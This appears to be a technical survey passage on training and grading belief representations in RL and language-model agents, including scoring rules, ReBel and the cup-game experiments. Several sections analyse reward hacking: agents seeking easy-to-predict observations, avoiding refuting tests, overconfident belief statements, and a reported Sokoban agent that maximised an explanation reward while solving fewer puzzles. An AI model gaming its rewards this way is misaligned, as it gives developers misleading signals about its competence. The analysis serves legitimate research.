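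Training on the true state does not teach an agent false certainty, because the usual prediction loss is lowest on average when the prediction matches the belief that the evidence supports. That loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the belief head gave to the right cup. After the agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds them empty, the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. A head that gives each of those two cups a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A head that gives cup 4 a probability of 0.9 and cup 2 a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, because its loss rises more when the cylinder is under cup 2 than it falls when the cylinder is under cup 4.

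Future observations need no privileged labels, since the agent soon sees the answer for itself. They can also encode a belief state. In the cup game, the chance that lifting cup 2 will reveal the red cylinder is simply the probability that the cylinder is there, so correct forecasts for all four lifts spell out the whole belief. In general, the chance of observing o after action a is

Pr(o | a, b) = Σₛ b(s) × Pr(o | s, a)

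Each forecast is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief b. With enough different actions and observations, only one belief fits all the forecasts. But if two states lead to the same observations whatever the agent does, no forecast can distinguish them.

*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* tested this idea on recordings of agents that moved at random. The researchers trained networks to predict upcoming images, then trained separate classifiers to read the agent's location from the networks' internal representations without altering the networks. In a square room where the agent could see only nearby squares, the decoded location was spread over many squares at first, then narrowed to three neighbouring squares when the agent saw a wall at step 32. The networks had therefore encoded uncertainty as well as location.

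The networks kept track of objects only if those objects affected later images. In one room, touching either of two objects sent the agent back to its starting point, while in an otherwise similar room, touching them had no effect. In the second room, the networks lost track of an object once the agent turned away. For one of the methods, the classifier's loss for the objects' positions was 0.086 in the first room and 0.164 in the second. The networks might also lose track of an object that is worth many points but barely changes the view. The researchers trained no policy, so their results cover only decodable beliefs.

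Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, trained a belief together with a policy that imitates an expert. (A POMDP is a partially observable task of the kind described earlier.) A second network is trained to distinguish the agent's beliefs and actions from the expert's, and the agent learns to make them harder to tell apart. The agent could remove most of the difference by producing the same belief in every situation, but that belief would be useless. The researchers prevented this by adding losses for predicting past and future observations and actions. Their agent did much better than one whose belief they had trained separately from the policy, which suggests that a belief benefits from both prediction, which keeps it informative about the world, and the policy's objective, which selects what matters for acting.

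The choice of target matters even when the belief is exact or nearly so. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) gave agents a belief computed by a separate program and compared ways of compressing it for the policy. They trained the compressing network in advance instead of using a joint loss. In one game, radio signals show the likely positions of five survivors. A network trained to reconstruct the full belief enabled the policy to visit all five almost every time. In a version where the agent could rescue only one person and had to pick the one with the faintest signal, that training helped little, but training the network to predict that person's location did help.

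In games where the agent had to search for something, training the network to predict a single best position could lower performance, because it discarded the uncertainty that makes searching worthwhile. A belief head trained only to name the most likely cup would have the same problem.

### The hidden-automaton experiments

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) measured reward, decodable state and the effect of that state on actions in the same set of tasks. Each task is a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between states as it receives symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 if not.

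In the five-state counter, the symbols are binary digits, and the state is the remainder when the number written so far is divided by 5. The agent wins if the final remainder is 0. After the digits 1 and 0 the number is 2, so a final 1 would make it 5 and the agent would win. The symbols fully determine the state, so the agent has to compute and remember it but never weigh uncertain evidence.

Because the machine is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate exactly by working backwards from the last step. For example, on a two-state machine that accepts if the number of 1s is even, with one step left, an agent in control always succeeds and a random symbol succeeds half the time, so the best rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Reward in the results below is the agent's success rate divided by the best possible rate. Random play succeeds half the time on this machine, so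 its reward is 0.67.

Two other measurements use the network's internal activations. The probe gap is the accuracy of a linear probe for the state minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The causal edit shifts the activations along the probe's direction for a state and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to the one predicted by the automaton's rules, again with a random shift for comparison. Allchin also confirmed that the small recurrent network used in the main experiments could represent the state perfectly if trained directly to do so, so a low probe gap meant that the agent had failed to learn the state, not that its network was too small.

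Agents trained on reward alone learned the state well in counters with two or three states, and adding a privileged loss for predicting the true state hardly changed their reward. With eleven states, training on reward alone produced only 31% of the probe gap achieved with the loss, and adding the loss raised reward by 0.43. Random symbols help explain why the state is hard to learn from reward alone. In the even-or-odd machine, a single random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, so the agent's earlier choices don't affect the reward unless it later reacts to that symbol.

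Allchin then tried a loss that needs no privileged labels. At each step of the five-state counter, the agent saw an extra symbol that identified the current state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. A belief head had to predict this symbol before it appeared. The table compares agents trained with and without this prediction loss. Both saw the same extra symbols, and the results are averaged over five training runs.

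| Five-state counter | Extra symbols alone | Extra symbols and prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe gap | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| Reward | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reward on longer episodes | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra symbols. When they were pure noise, reward was only 0.50 and the probe gap +0.14, even with the prediction loss. When the symbols were informative, adding the loss raised the probe gap to the level reached with privileged labels. The loss changed ordinary reward by 0.03, which is less than the variation between runs. It helped most clearly on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols, which were longer than the 4 to 32 used in training, although results there varied considerably (standard deviation 0.14).

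The causal edit gives some evidence that agents trained with auxiliary losses used the state. In seven such policies, the edit produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, while random shifts did so in 0% to 21%.

Other agents encoded the state and still played badly. In a task where the sequence must end in 1000, the probe gap was +0.62 but reward was only 0.41. In a similar task where the sequence must end in 101, Allchin applied the causal edit to five agents trained from different random starting points. The edit produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random shifts. Two of the agents were no more sensitive to the edit than to a random shift, much like the agent with two units. In the other three, the state did influence the action, and at least part of the problem was how they used it. Reward and the probe could not have distinguished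 these two problems.

A starker case came from a preliminary test in which Allchin trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a seven-state counter, using reward alone and without letting it reason in writing. In one run, reward fell to 6% of the optimum, well below random play, yet a probe could still identify the state with 78% accuracy, where chance was 20% at most. The model had already carried this information before training began.

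The opposite case, in which an agent earns high reward without representing the state, was rare. Allchin trained agents on 153 new automata, and in 106 of them the probe recovered less than half of the available information about the state. Only 2 of those 106 reached 85% of the best possible reward. Shortcuts make this possible. In one short version of the seven-state counter, where the agent controls 80% of the symbols, a policy that remembers only the last four symbols can earn 96% of the optimum. Such an agent would look competent until it met a situation that required a longer memory.

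### What a shared layer guarantees

Sharing a layer guarantees that the prediction loss can shape the information available to the policy, but the effect may be small. *SkyNet* (2026) trained a planning agent for a card game. With belief heads, the agent's internal state contained only modest information about the hidden cards, compared with none in an agent without them.

Training a hidden layer to predict the state of the world does not make the action depend on the belief head's output. A developer could delete the head after training, and every action would stay the same. Nasir and colleagues present their agent's predicted text as a readable account of what it believes at each step. Their probes support the claim that the shared layer contains much of this information, but they did not change the layer's contents to see whether the agent would act differently. The text and the action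 are both computed from that layer, but they may use different parts of it.

Better play does not show that the policy uses the predicted facts either. Zheng and colleagues found that predicting randomly chosen features of future observations worked about as well as carefully designed auxiliary tasks. A prediction loss can evidently improve the shared layer in general ways, whatever it predicts. In the grid experiments, for instance, it kept the network's activations more varied, which may account for some of the gain.

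*Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation* (Kwon, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter design, in which a summary of the agent's history is trained only to predict observations and is the policy's only input. Agents with more accurate predictions tended to earn more reward. In some tasks, though, reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy even when the predictions became accurate.

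## Grading the beliefs an agent writes down

A belief that a language model writes before it acts is more closely connected to the action than a belief head's output is, because the model can read the text when choosing what to do. Training can also reward the text directly. What the model learns from this reward depends on what the grader compares the belief with, how it scores the comparison, and which words of the agent's output are trained on that score.

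### Getting an agent to write a belief

Developers usually start with a prompt that asks for a belief, some reasoning and an action in separately marked blocks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, call their method ReBel. They first fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 390 expert runs of household tasks and 500 of shopping tasks. The fine-tuned model completed only 3.6% of the household tasks, but it had learned the format. Later training deducted 0.1 for badly formed output. The prompt shows the model its previous belief, its two most recent actions and its current observation, but not earlier ones, so the written belief has to serve as the agent's memory.

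Writing down beliefs can help an agent even when no one grades them. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with image input on five kinds of task, rewarding them for success and for following a set format. Agents that wrote no reasoning scored 0.28 on average, those that reasoned freely scored 0.67, and those that had to describe the current state and predict the next one scored 0.76. A fair test of a belief reward must therefore compare it with an agent that writes beliefs but isn't graded on them.

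Wang and colleagues then had a language model grade the descriptions and predictions against the true state, taken from the simulator. With this reward and a new way of assigning credit, the average rose to 0.82. A variant of Sin and colleagues' method grades the agent's belief line against the belief that the evidence supports, which their simulator can compute. Computing it requires known rules and a manageable number of possibilities. ReBel compares beliefs with what the agent observes next, so it needs neither a judge nor access to hidden facts.

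### Scoring a belief about the cups

After the agent lifts cups 1 and 3, the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Suppose a grader who knows the cylinder's location scores the agent's stated belief by the fraction of named cups that are correct. "Cups 2, 4" always scores 1/2. "Cup 4" scores either 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer "Cups 2, 4", the accurate statement of its belief.

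If a faint rattle makes the probability 60% for cup 4 and 40% for cup 2, the score favours overconfidence. Answering "cup 4" now scores 0.6 on average, while "cups 2, 4" still scores 0.5. The expected score is always the average probability of the named cups, so naming only the most likely cup is the best strategy. Sin and colleagues make a similar criticism of the judge in Agent-BRACE, another method that grades stated beliefs against the true state.

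The problem is the formula, not the use of the true state. Let P be the supported belief, F the stated distribution, and S(F, y) the score if y is true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no F has a higher expected score than P. It is strictly proper if every F other than P has a lower expected score.

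The log score, ln F(y), which is the usual prediction loss for hidden layers with its sign reversed, is strictly proper. If the agent gives cup 4 a probability of q in the 60/40 case, its expected score is

0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The expected Brier score also peaks at q = 0.6. The score is −(q − z)², where z is 1 if the cylinder is under cup 4 and 0 if not. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and z instead encourages the agent to report certainty.

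| Probability stated for cup 4 | Log score | Brier score | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.673 | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | −0.984 | −0.33 | −0.42 |
| 1.0 | minus infinity | −0.40 | −0.40 |

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses the plain difference but changes the target. The method samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's stated confidence with a blend of two numbers: the share of the sampled answers that were right, and 1 if this answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. Suppose six of ten answers are right, the model cannot tell which, and the blend weights both numbers equally. The target is then 0.8 for the six right answers and 0.3 for the four wrong ones. The confidence that minimizes the average difference is 0.8, although the true chance of being right is 0.6. Using only the share of right answers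 as the target would remove this bias.

### Why harsh penalties lead to hedging

When an agent lists cups instead of giving probabilities, Sin and colleagues treat the named cups as equally likely. If the list omits the correct cup, the log score would be minus infinity, so they use −50 instead. After two lifts, "cups 2, 4" scores −ln 2, or −0.69. "All" scores only slightly worse, at −ln 4, or −1.39, while "cup 4" averages −25.

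The penalty for an omission is so large that even a tiny doubt justifies a longer list. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that cup 3 was empty. Adding cup 3 to "cups 2, 4" raises the penalty by about 0.4 (ln 3 − ln 2) if the cup was empty and lowers it by about 49 if the cylinder is there. Weighted by their probabilities, the increase is 0.40 and the reduction is 0.49, so the agent should list cup 3.

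Sin and colleagues counter this by deducting 50 times the share of named cups that the evidence excludes. "All" then loses another 25 and scores −26.39, about as bad as "cup 4". The best list under this rule includes a cup only if it is more likely than not to still be possible. They give both scores a small weight and rely mainly on the decision the list implies. A planning program picks an action as if the list were the true posterior, and they score that action using the real posterior. "Cup 4" implies answering at once, which the evidence does not justify, so it loses 7.42 points.

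Other researchers have also derived belief scores from decisions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward for a decision over many levels of risk. In a simple version of the calculation, a model with stated confidence p answers only if p exceeds a threshold t, and an answer earns z − t, where z is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives

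zp − p²/2 = ½ × [z − (p − z)²]

This is the average of a reward for being right and the Brier score. To do well across all these decisions, a model should state its confidence honestly. But the decisions are imaginary, and its real decisions need not depend on p.

### When a good score spoils the answer

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same sum, z − (p − z)², to train models to give both an answer and a confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this approach provably encourages accurate answers and calibrated confidence for a particular class of proper scoring rules, and the cups example shows why that restriction matters.

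With the evidence split evenly, an agent that answers "cup 4" with confidence 0.5 expects 0.5 for the answer and −0.25 from the Brier score, for a total of 0.25. If it answers "cup 1", which it has already lifted, with confidence 0, it expects a total of 0, so "cup 4" is the better choice. With the log score, the expected total for "cup 4" falls to 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the total for "cup 1" is still 0. The agent then does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence in it. A strictly proper score can therefore lead an agent to choose a worse action if that choice affects how well its stated belief can score.

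Even a good scoring rule helps only if the model tries the right confidence values during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence values the model actually writes. A model that always writes 0.9 never learns that 0.6 would have scored better. *ConfTuner* (2025) avoids this by applying a Brier loss to the model's probabilities for all the confidence values it could write.

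### ReBel

Tang and colleagues tested ReBel in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated store where the agent must buy a product that fits an instruction. The agent's belief is a set of claims, called predicates, from a fixed list. In a kitchen, these include which places it has visited and where it has seen a mug.

The next observation usually bears on only a few claims. An observability mask, mₖ, is 1 if the agent can now check claim k and 0 if not, and Cₖ is 1 if the observation supports what the agent stated. The consistency reward is the share of checkable claims that were right:

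consistency reward = Σₖ mₖCₖ ÷ Σₖ mₖ

If an agent makes four claims and the next observation confirms one and refutes another, the agent earns a reward of 1/2, because the two unchecked claims don't count. When no claim can be checked, the main definition assigns no reward, while a version in the appendix assigns a reward of 0, the same as when every claim is wrong.

A buffer stores claims that the agent cannot check yet. If the agent writes that there is an apple in the fridge and opens the fridge five turns later, the score applies to the turn when it made the claim. By the paper's formula, the buffer holds only predicates that the agent stated to be true, so a belief that the fridge contains no apple would not get a delayed score.

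The reward depends only on whether each claim is true or false, so it cannot train the agent to express calibrated uncertainty. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, the agent maximizes its expected reward by asserting it. ReBel trains an agent to state the most likely version of each fact, whereas Sin and colleagues' belief line can include several possibilities.

ReBel also uses the stated beliefs to decide which turns to compare. It builds on GRPO, a common training method that runs the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than average. A related method, GiGPO, also compares individual turns that share an observation, while ReBel compares turns in which the agent stated the same belief. For each turn, ReBel adds up the task reward and the weighted consistency reward from that turn on, counting later rewards less. It subtracts the average total for turns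 with the same belief and divides by the standard deviation of those totals. It adds half of the result to a score for the success of the whole attempt, and uses the sum to train the belief, the reasoning and the action together.

The belief reward therefore enters the return credited to actions, despite the paper's title. This effect on actions is especially important because the group average is subtracted. Suppose the agent often writes that a key is in a box, and the next observation always shows that it isn't. Every turn with that stated belief gets the same consistency reward of 0, so subtracting the average removes the penalty for the false belief. The reward matters only when turns with the same stated belief lead to different totals. Those differences come from the situations in which the agent wrote the belief, from luck, and from what it did next. Tang and colleagues present the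 effect on actions as a strength that lets the model "strengthen actions that keep the belief correct".

| | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | WebShop average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 75.8 |
| GiGPO, better variant on each measure | 86.7% | 67.4% | 83.5 |
| ReBel | 93.2% | 75.1% | 79.8 |

ReBel completed the most tasks in both settings, although GiGPO had a higher average score in WebShop, where partly suitable products earn some credit. ReBel's advantage was largest on ALFWorld tasks that involve finding and placing two objects. It succeeded on 96.5% of these, compared with 79.5% for the better GiGPO variant. ReBel also reached GRPO's final ALFWorld performance with about half the training.

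Little of this improvement came from grading beliefs. Tang and colleagues added the parts of ReBel one at a time, starting from GRPO with the same fine-tuned model:

| Version | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9% |
| With a written belief | 78.1% |
| With turns grouped by stated belief | 93.0% |
| With the consistency reward | 96.9% |

The consistency reward added 3.9 percentage points, or five of the 128 test tasks. The complete method averaged 93.2% over three training runs with a standard deviation of 4.1, so that difference could be due to chance. The larger gains came from writing beliefs and using them to organize comparisons, neither of which requires checking whether the beliefs are true.

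One of the paper's examples shows that an agent can succeed even when most of its predictions are wrong. The agent had to put a clean mug in a coffee machine, and before each move it wrote what it expected to see. It predicted a mug, bread and a pan on the first countertop but found a phone and a credit card. It predicted apples, forks and a potato in a sink that held a bottle and a spatula. Of its first seven predictions, only the one about picking up the mug was right. It still finished in eight steps, and it accurately recorded where it had been and what it was holding. Either the consistency reward did not cover these predictions, or it failed to correct them.

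### Choosing observations that are easy to predict

When an agent's beliefs are graded against later observations, it can raise its score without improving those beliefs, because its actions determine what it will observe. It can choose actions whose results it already predicts well. The theory of scoring rules normally assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event, an assumption Boeken and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

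The following numbers are hypothetical. As before, a correct answer in the cup game earns 1 point and each lift deducts 0.1. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3. Before each further lift, it predicts whether it will see the red cylinder, and a correct prediction earns 0.2.

| Plan | Task reward | Belief reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "cup 4" now | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lift cup 2, then answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
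| Lift cup 1 five more times, then cup 2, then answer | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The agent gets the most reward by repeatedly lifting a cup that it knows does not hide the red cylinder. Its beliefs are all accurate and it gets the right answer, but the belief reward gives it an incentive to make pointless lifts.

A strictly proper score would not solve this, because it makes honesty the best choice for any given observation but does not determine which observation the agent should seek. Under the log score, a certain and correct prediction earns 0 and a 50/50 prediction earns −0.69, so repeating a lift no longer raises the agent's score. But lifting cup 2 now carries a penalty that the agent can avoid by not looking. With a weight of λ on the belief score, lifting cup 2 is worth 0.9 − 0.69λ, and guessing at once is worth 0.5. The agent should therefore guess at once when λ exceeds about 0.58.

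ReBel's design permits the first kind of distortion, because its consistency reward is never negative and an action's return includes the rewards for later beliefs. Some evidence suggests that the agents did not prolong their games to collect more of this reward. The average ALFWorld attempt shortened from 29.9 steps to 9.2 during training, and the success rate rose slightly when Tang and colleagues added the reward. The agents could still have developed a milder preference for predictable observations while playing faster and more successfully.

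Putting too much weight on a related reward can hurt an agent's performance on its task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, trained agents to describe the state before and after each move. The model then scored how well each possible action explained the change between the two descriptions. The agent received a larger consistency reward when the action it had taken scored well above the best alternative, and this reward was assigned to the turn in which it acted. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent solved 58% of puzzles when the reward had a suitable weight. With a weight of 0.5, it solved only 29%, while the consistency reward quickly approached its maximum. Liu and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, in which the agent learns to explain its moves but does worse at the task.

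The agent may have chosen moves with obvious effects or written descriptions that revealed the move, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Copying is a danger. When the model could see its earlier actions while identifying the move, it solved only 39% of puzzles. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses the gap between prediction and observation to drive exploration. This removes the incentive to seek safe observations, but it can make an agent seek surprises unrelated to its task.

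A stated belief can also discourage the test that would refute it. An agent that writes "the door is locked" may never try the handle, and ReBel's mask then leaves the claim unscored. A prediction is called performative if making it affects the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world through such predictions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues found that the best-scoring predictions in their simulations were often off by more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that brought the error close to zero if the prediction had limited influence, but they proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

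Asking for a separate prediction for each possible action seems to help, since the truth of "if I try the handle, the door will open" doesn't depend on whether the agent tries it. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules can still fail, because the predictions affect which action the agent takes and therefore which prediction gets scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a remedy from Chen and colleagues, in which the agent chooses its action at random and every action has some chance of being chosen. If the grader also divides each score by the probability of the action taken, a prediction about a rare action counts for more when it is scored. The agent then gains nothing on average by steering towards actions whose outcomes are easy to predict, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be bad.

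If a simulator can compute the supported belief, grading against it avoids the problem. In Sin and colleagues' method, later observations don't affect the reward, and each turn receives only its own reward. The belief "Cups 2, 4" gets the same score whether the agent then lifts cup 2, lifts cup 1 again or guesses.

### Which words the reward trains

Even then, a belief reward can still affect the action directly if it trains the whole turn. Training makes each token in a turn more or less likely according to the credit it receives. If the developer assigns separate credit to the belief and the action, the update has the form

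belief credit × ∇ log π(belief | history) + action credit × ∇ log π(action | history, belief)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the text, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. If the belief score contributes only to the belief credit, it doesn't directly reinforce or discourage the action. If it also contributes to the action credit, an accurate belief reinforces whatever action follows it.

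Sin and colleagues' scores for the cup game show how this can go wrong. Suppose training compares only these two turns:

| Turn | Belief score | Action score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "cups 2, 4", then answers "cup 4" | −0.07 | −7.42 | −7.49 |
| Writes "all", then lifts cup 2 | −2.64 | 0 | −2.64 |

Training the whole turn on the belief score alone reinforces the premature answer along with the accurate line. Training it on the sum reinforces the inaccurate line along with the sensible lift. Separate credit would reinforce the accurate line, "cups 2, 4", and the lift. With many samples, the good belief may appear with the good action often enough for training to favor both. This will be harder if the model habitually writes accurate lines just before it guesses.

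ReBel trains the whole turn, as do Wang and colleagues, who calculate credit for each turn and apply it to every token. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* calculates separate credit for the reasoning and the stated confidence. Sin and colleagues' main method scores only the action but trains the belief line along with it. When they add the belief score, they reinforce the whole turn only if the belief line is nearly exact. If the action is good but the belief line is not nearly exact, they reinforce only the action.

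Separate credit removes the direct incentive to take actions with predictable results, but an indirect incentive remains if the grader uses later observations. The belief comes before the action and can influence it, so training may still favour writing "the door is locked" because it leads the agent to leave the door alone, which has a predictable result. Only a grade that doesn't depend on the action, such as one based on the belief the evidence supports, also removes this indirect incentive.

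Separate credit also means that the belief reward can improve the action only through shared weights or through the model's use of the belief it wrote. This influence may be weak, since the agent's accuracy did not improve when Sin and colleagues rewarded the belief line alone.

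## An experiment that rewards beliefs and actions separately

Sin and colleagues compared rewarding the belief line alone, the action alone, and the two together. This comparison is a fairly direct test of whether rewarding stated beliefs improves an agent's actions. The belief reward did not improve them, but it made the agent more likely to act on a belief line that named a single answer, even when the evidence did not support that answer.

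### The agents and their tasks

The researchers trained three models that take both images and text: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. The models have 4 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards. The training used HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks. Three are tabletop games: the cup game, one about finding which button lights which lamp, and one about finding which block slides farthest. The others include Minesweeper and MiniGrid, where the agent must work out which of three rooms holds a key.

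The tests used 756 new games from the same tasks, plus two benchmarks that the agents had never seen. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture up to 35 times, then picks one of eight or ten answers to a question such as which fish the picture shows. In RoboQuest, it searches a simulated kitchen and tests objects, for example by weighing parcels to find the odd ones.

At each turn, the agent reasons in writing, states its belief line and acts. At the next turn, it sees its latest belief line and all its past actions and observations, but none of its earlier reasoning.

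### How the simulator scores an action

Observations in the training tasks are deterministic, so the simulator can compute the exact posterior just by crossing out the possibilities that the evidence rules out. The planning program mentioned earlier, which Sin and colleagues call the teacher, uses this posterior to value each possible action. The action term is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose the agent's action. After the agent lifts cups 1 and 3, the calculation runs as follows:

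1. Answering now is right half the time, so its value is ln 0.5, or −0.69.
2. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 settles the matter but takes a step, which multiplies the value of a correct answer by 0.98. Its value is ln 0.98, or −0.02.
3. The teacher divides the difference, −0.67, by a temperature of 0.1, which makes it strongly prefer the better action. The result is −6.73, so it answers with probability 1/(1 + e^6.73), or about 0.0012.
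4. It divides this probability equally between cups 2 and 4. "Cup 4" gets about 0.0006, whose logarithm is −7.42, while a lift scores almost 0.

The guess gets this score even if the cylinder is under cup 4. The example assumes the agent always names a cup it has reason to think most likely. The teacher also tracks how often this assumption holds and waits for more evidence where the agent's answers are unreliable.

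The training method samples at least 32 turns from the same point in a game and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The optional belief term adds the scores for the belief line described earlier.

### Rewarding the belief, the action or both

Sin and colleagues compared the different rewards on Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in success.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
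|---|---|---|---|
| None, but writes a belief line | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Belief term alone | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Action term alone | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Both terms | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Action term alone, larger sample | 36.2 | 28.7 | 61.2 |

The three versions in the middle rows each learned from 200 points in games per training phase, while the version in the last row learned from 800. Rewarding the belief alone left accuracy unchanged on HiddenGames and lowered it on the other two benchmarks. Rewarding the action alone raised accuracy on all three.

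This could be a case of decoupling, but only if the belief lines improved while the actions did not. Sin and colleagues do not report in the paper or its appendices how exact the lines became under the belief term alone. Training may not have improved them.

The version with the belief term alone also lacked a safeguard that the other versions had, which kept training from reinforcing any action that the teacher rated at least 20 times less likely than its best one. Sin and colleagues removed this rule because it depends on the teacher's rating of the action. Without it, rewarding accurate lines could reinforce premature guesses, which may have contributed to the sharp drop on RoboQuest. A reward that trained only the words of the line might have done less harm.

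Comparing the action term alone with both terms together is cleaner, though adding the belief term also changes which words training reinforces. With both terms, accuracy was about the same on HiddenGames, 2.2 points lower on Pro-Worlds and 9.7 points lower on RoboQuest. Each figure averages three tests of a single trained model. When Sin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B three times with small changes to the settings, its accuracy varied by up to about 4 points, so only the RoboQuest drop is clearly larger than that variation. Tang and colleagues' consistency reward likewise made little difference to an agent that already wrote beliefs and learned from turns grouped by those beliefs.

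The belief term did not raise the accuracy of the other two models either, but those comparisons are weaker. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the version trained on the action term alone had four times as many samples. It scored 4.7 points higher on RoboQuest, but Qwen3-VL-4B gained 5.7 points there from the larger sample alone. For Qwen3.5-4B, the two versions also differed in training length and schedule.

### Following the line more than the evidence

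The belief term did change how the agent's actions related to its lines. The next table compares the two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B trained on samples of the same size. A line is exact if it names every answer the evidence allows and no others.

| | Action term alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| **HiddenGames** | | |
| Lines that are exact | 39% | 57% |
| Answers after a single-answer line, evidence allows one answer | 83% | 98% |
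| Answers after a single-answer line, evidence allows several | 44% | 95% |
| **Pro-Worlds** | | |
| Lines that are exact | 60% | 82% |
| Answers after a single-answer line, evidence allows one answer | 59% | 92% |
| Answers after a single-answer line, evidence allows several | 30% | 84% |

With both terms, the agent wrote exact lines more often. But once it named a single answer, it nearly always gave that answer immediately, whether or not the evidence supported it. On HiddenGames, the evidence still allowed several answers on about half of these turns. The agent's actions had become easier to predict from its lines, but they depended less on whether those lines were justified.

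The combined reward may encourage this habit. Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, writes "cup 4" and then lifts cup 2. The line is unjustified but the move is right, so the action term scores the move almost 0. Adding the belief term brings the turn's score to −9.92. If the other sampled turns scored higher, training makes the whole turn less likely, including the sensible lift. This effect should average out over many samples, because answering after the same line scores even lower (−17.34), but it may not fully do so in a small sample.

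The contrast between 83% and 44% on HiddenGames also overstates how well the agent trained on the action term alone responded to the evidence. Across all three models, the main agents trained this way answered after 78.6% of single-answer lines in the tabletop games when the evidence was sufficient and 78.5% when it was not. In MiniGrid and Minesweeper, where agents almost never gather sufficient evidence, Qwen3-VL-4B answered after only 6.5% of such lines. These two games therefore lower the HiddenGames figure for insufficient evidence but hardly affect the figure for sufficient evidence.

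When Qwen3-VL-4B named a single answer but kept working, it usually tested that answer. In the cup game, it lifted the cup it had just named in 46 of 48 such cases. The check rarely corrected a mistake. After naming a wrong answer, the model named the same one in its next line 66% of the time.

The difference on Pro-Worlds is more convincing and appears in all three models. But evidence accumulates with each move, so an agent that simply became more willing to answer as the game went on would produce a similar pattern.

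### Answering while the line names several possibilities

Sin and colleagues' main finding is about lines that still name several answers. The table shows how often the agents answered after such a line despite insufficient evidence, both without training and after training on the action term alone.

| Model | Tabletop games | MiniGrid and Minesweeper | Pro-Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.9% → 0.1% | 15.7% → 0.1% | 3.2% → 0.9% |
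| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.9% → 0.6% | 28.9% → 1.3% | 8.5% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.2% → 0.1% | 21.3% → 0.1% | 7.5% → 2.2% |

Across all nine settings, the rate fell from 3–68% to 0.1–2.2%. On Pro-Worlds, nearly all the remaining cases came after the agent had used all 35 moves and could only answer.

The agents stopped contradicting their belief lines, even though the action term does not depend on those lines. They still answered early when their lines named one answer, so they had not simply learned to stop answering early whatever they had written. In the tabletop games, when the evidence was insufficient, Qwen3-VL-4B answered after 72.6% of lines that named one answer but only 0.6% of lines that named several.

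Sin and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from better lines and how much from a different response to them. For Qwen3-VL-4B in the tabletop games, the calculation uses these figures, all for turns with insufficient evidence:

| | Untrained | Trained on the action term |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that name one answer | 30.0% | 5.2% |
| Answers after a line naming one answer | 97.5% | 72.6% |
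| Answers after a line naming several | 67.9% | 0.6% |
| Answers overall | 77% | 4% |

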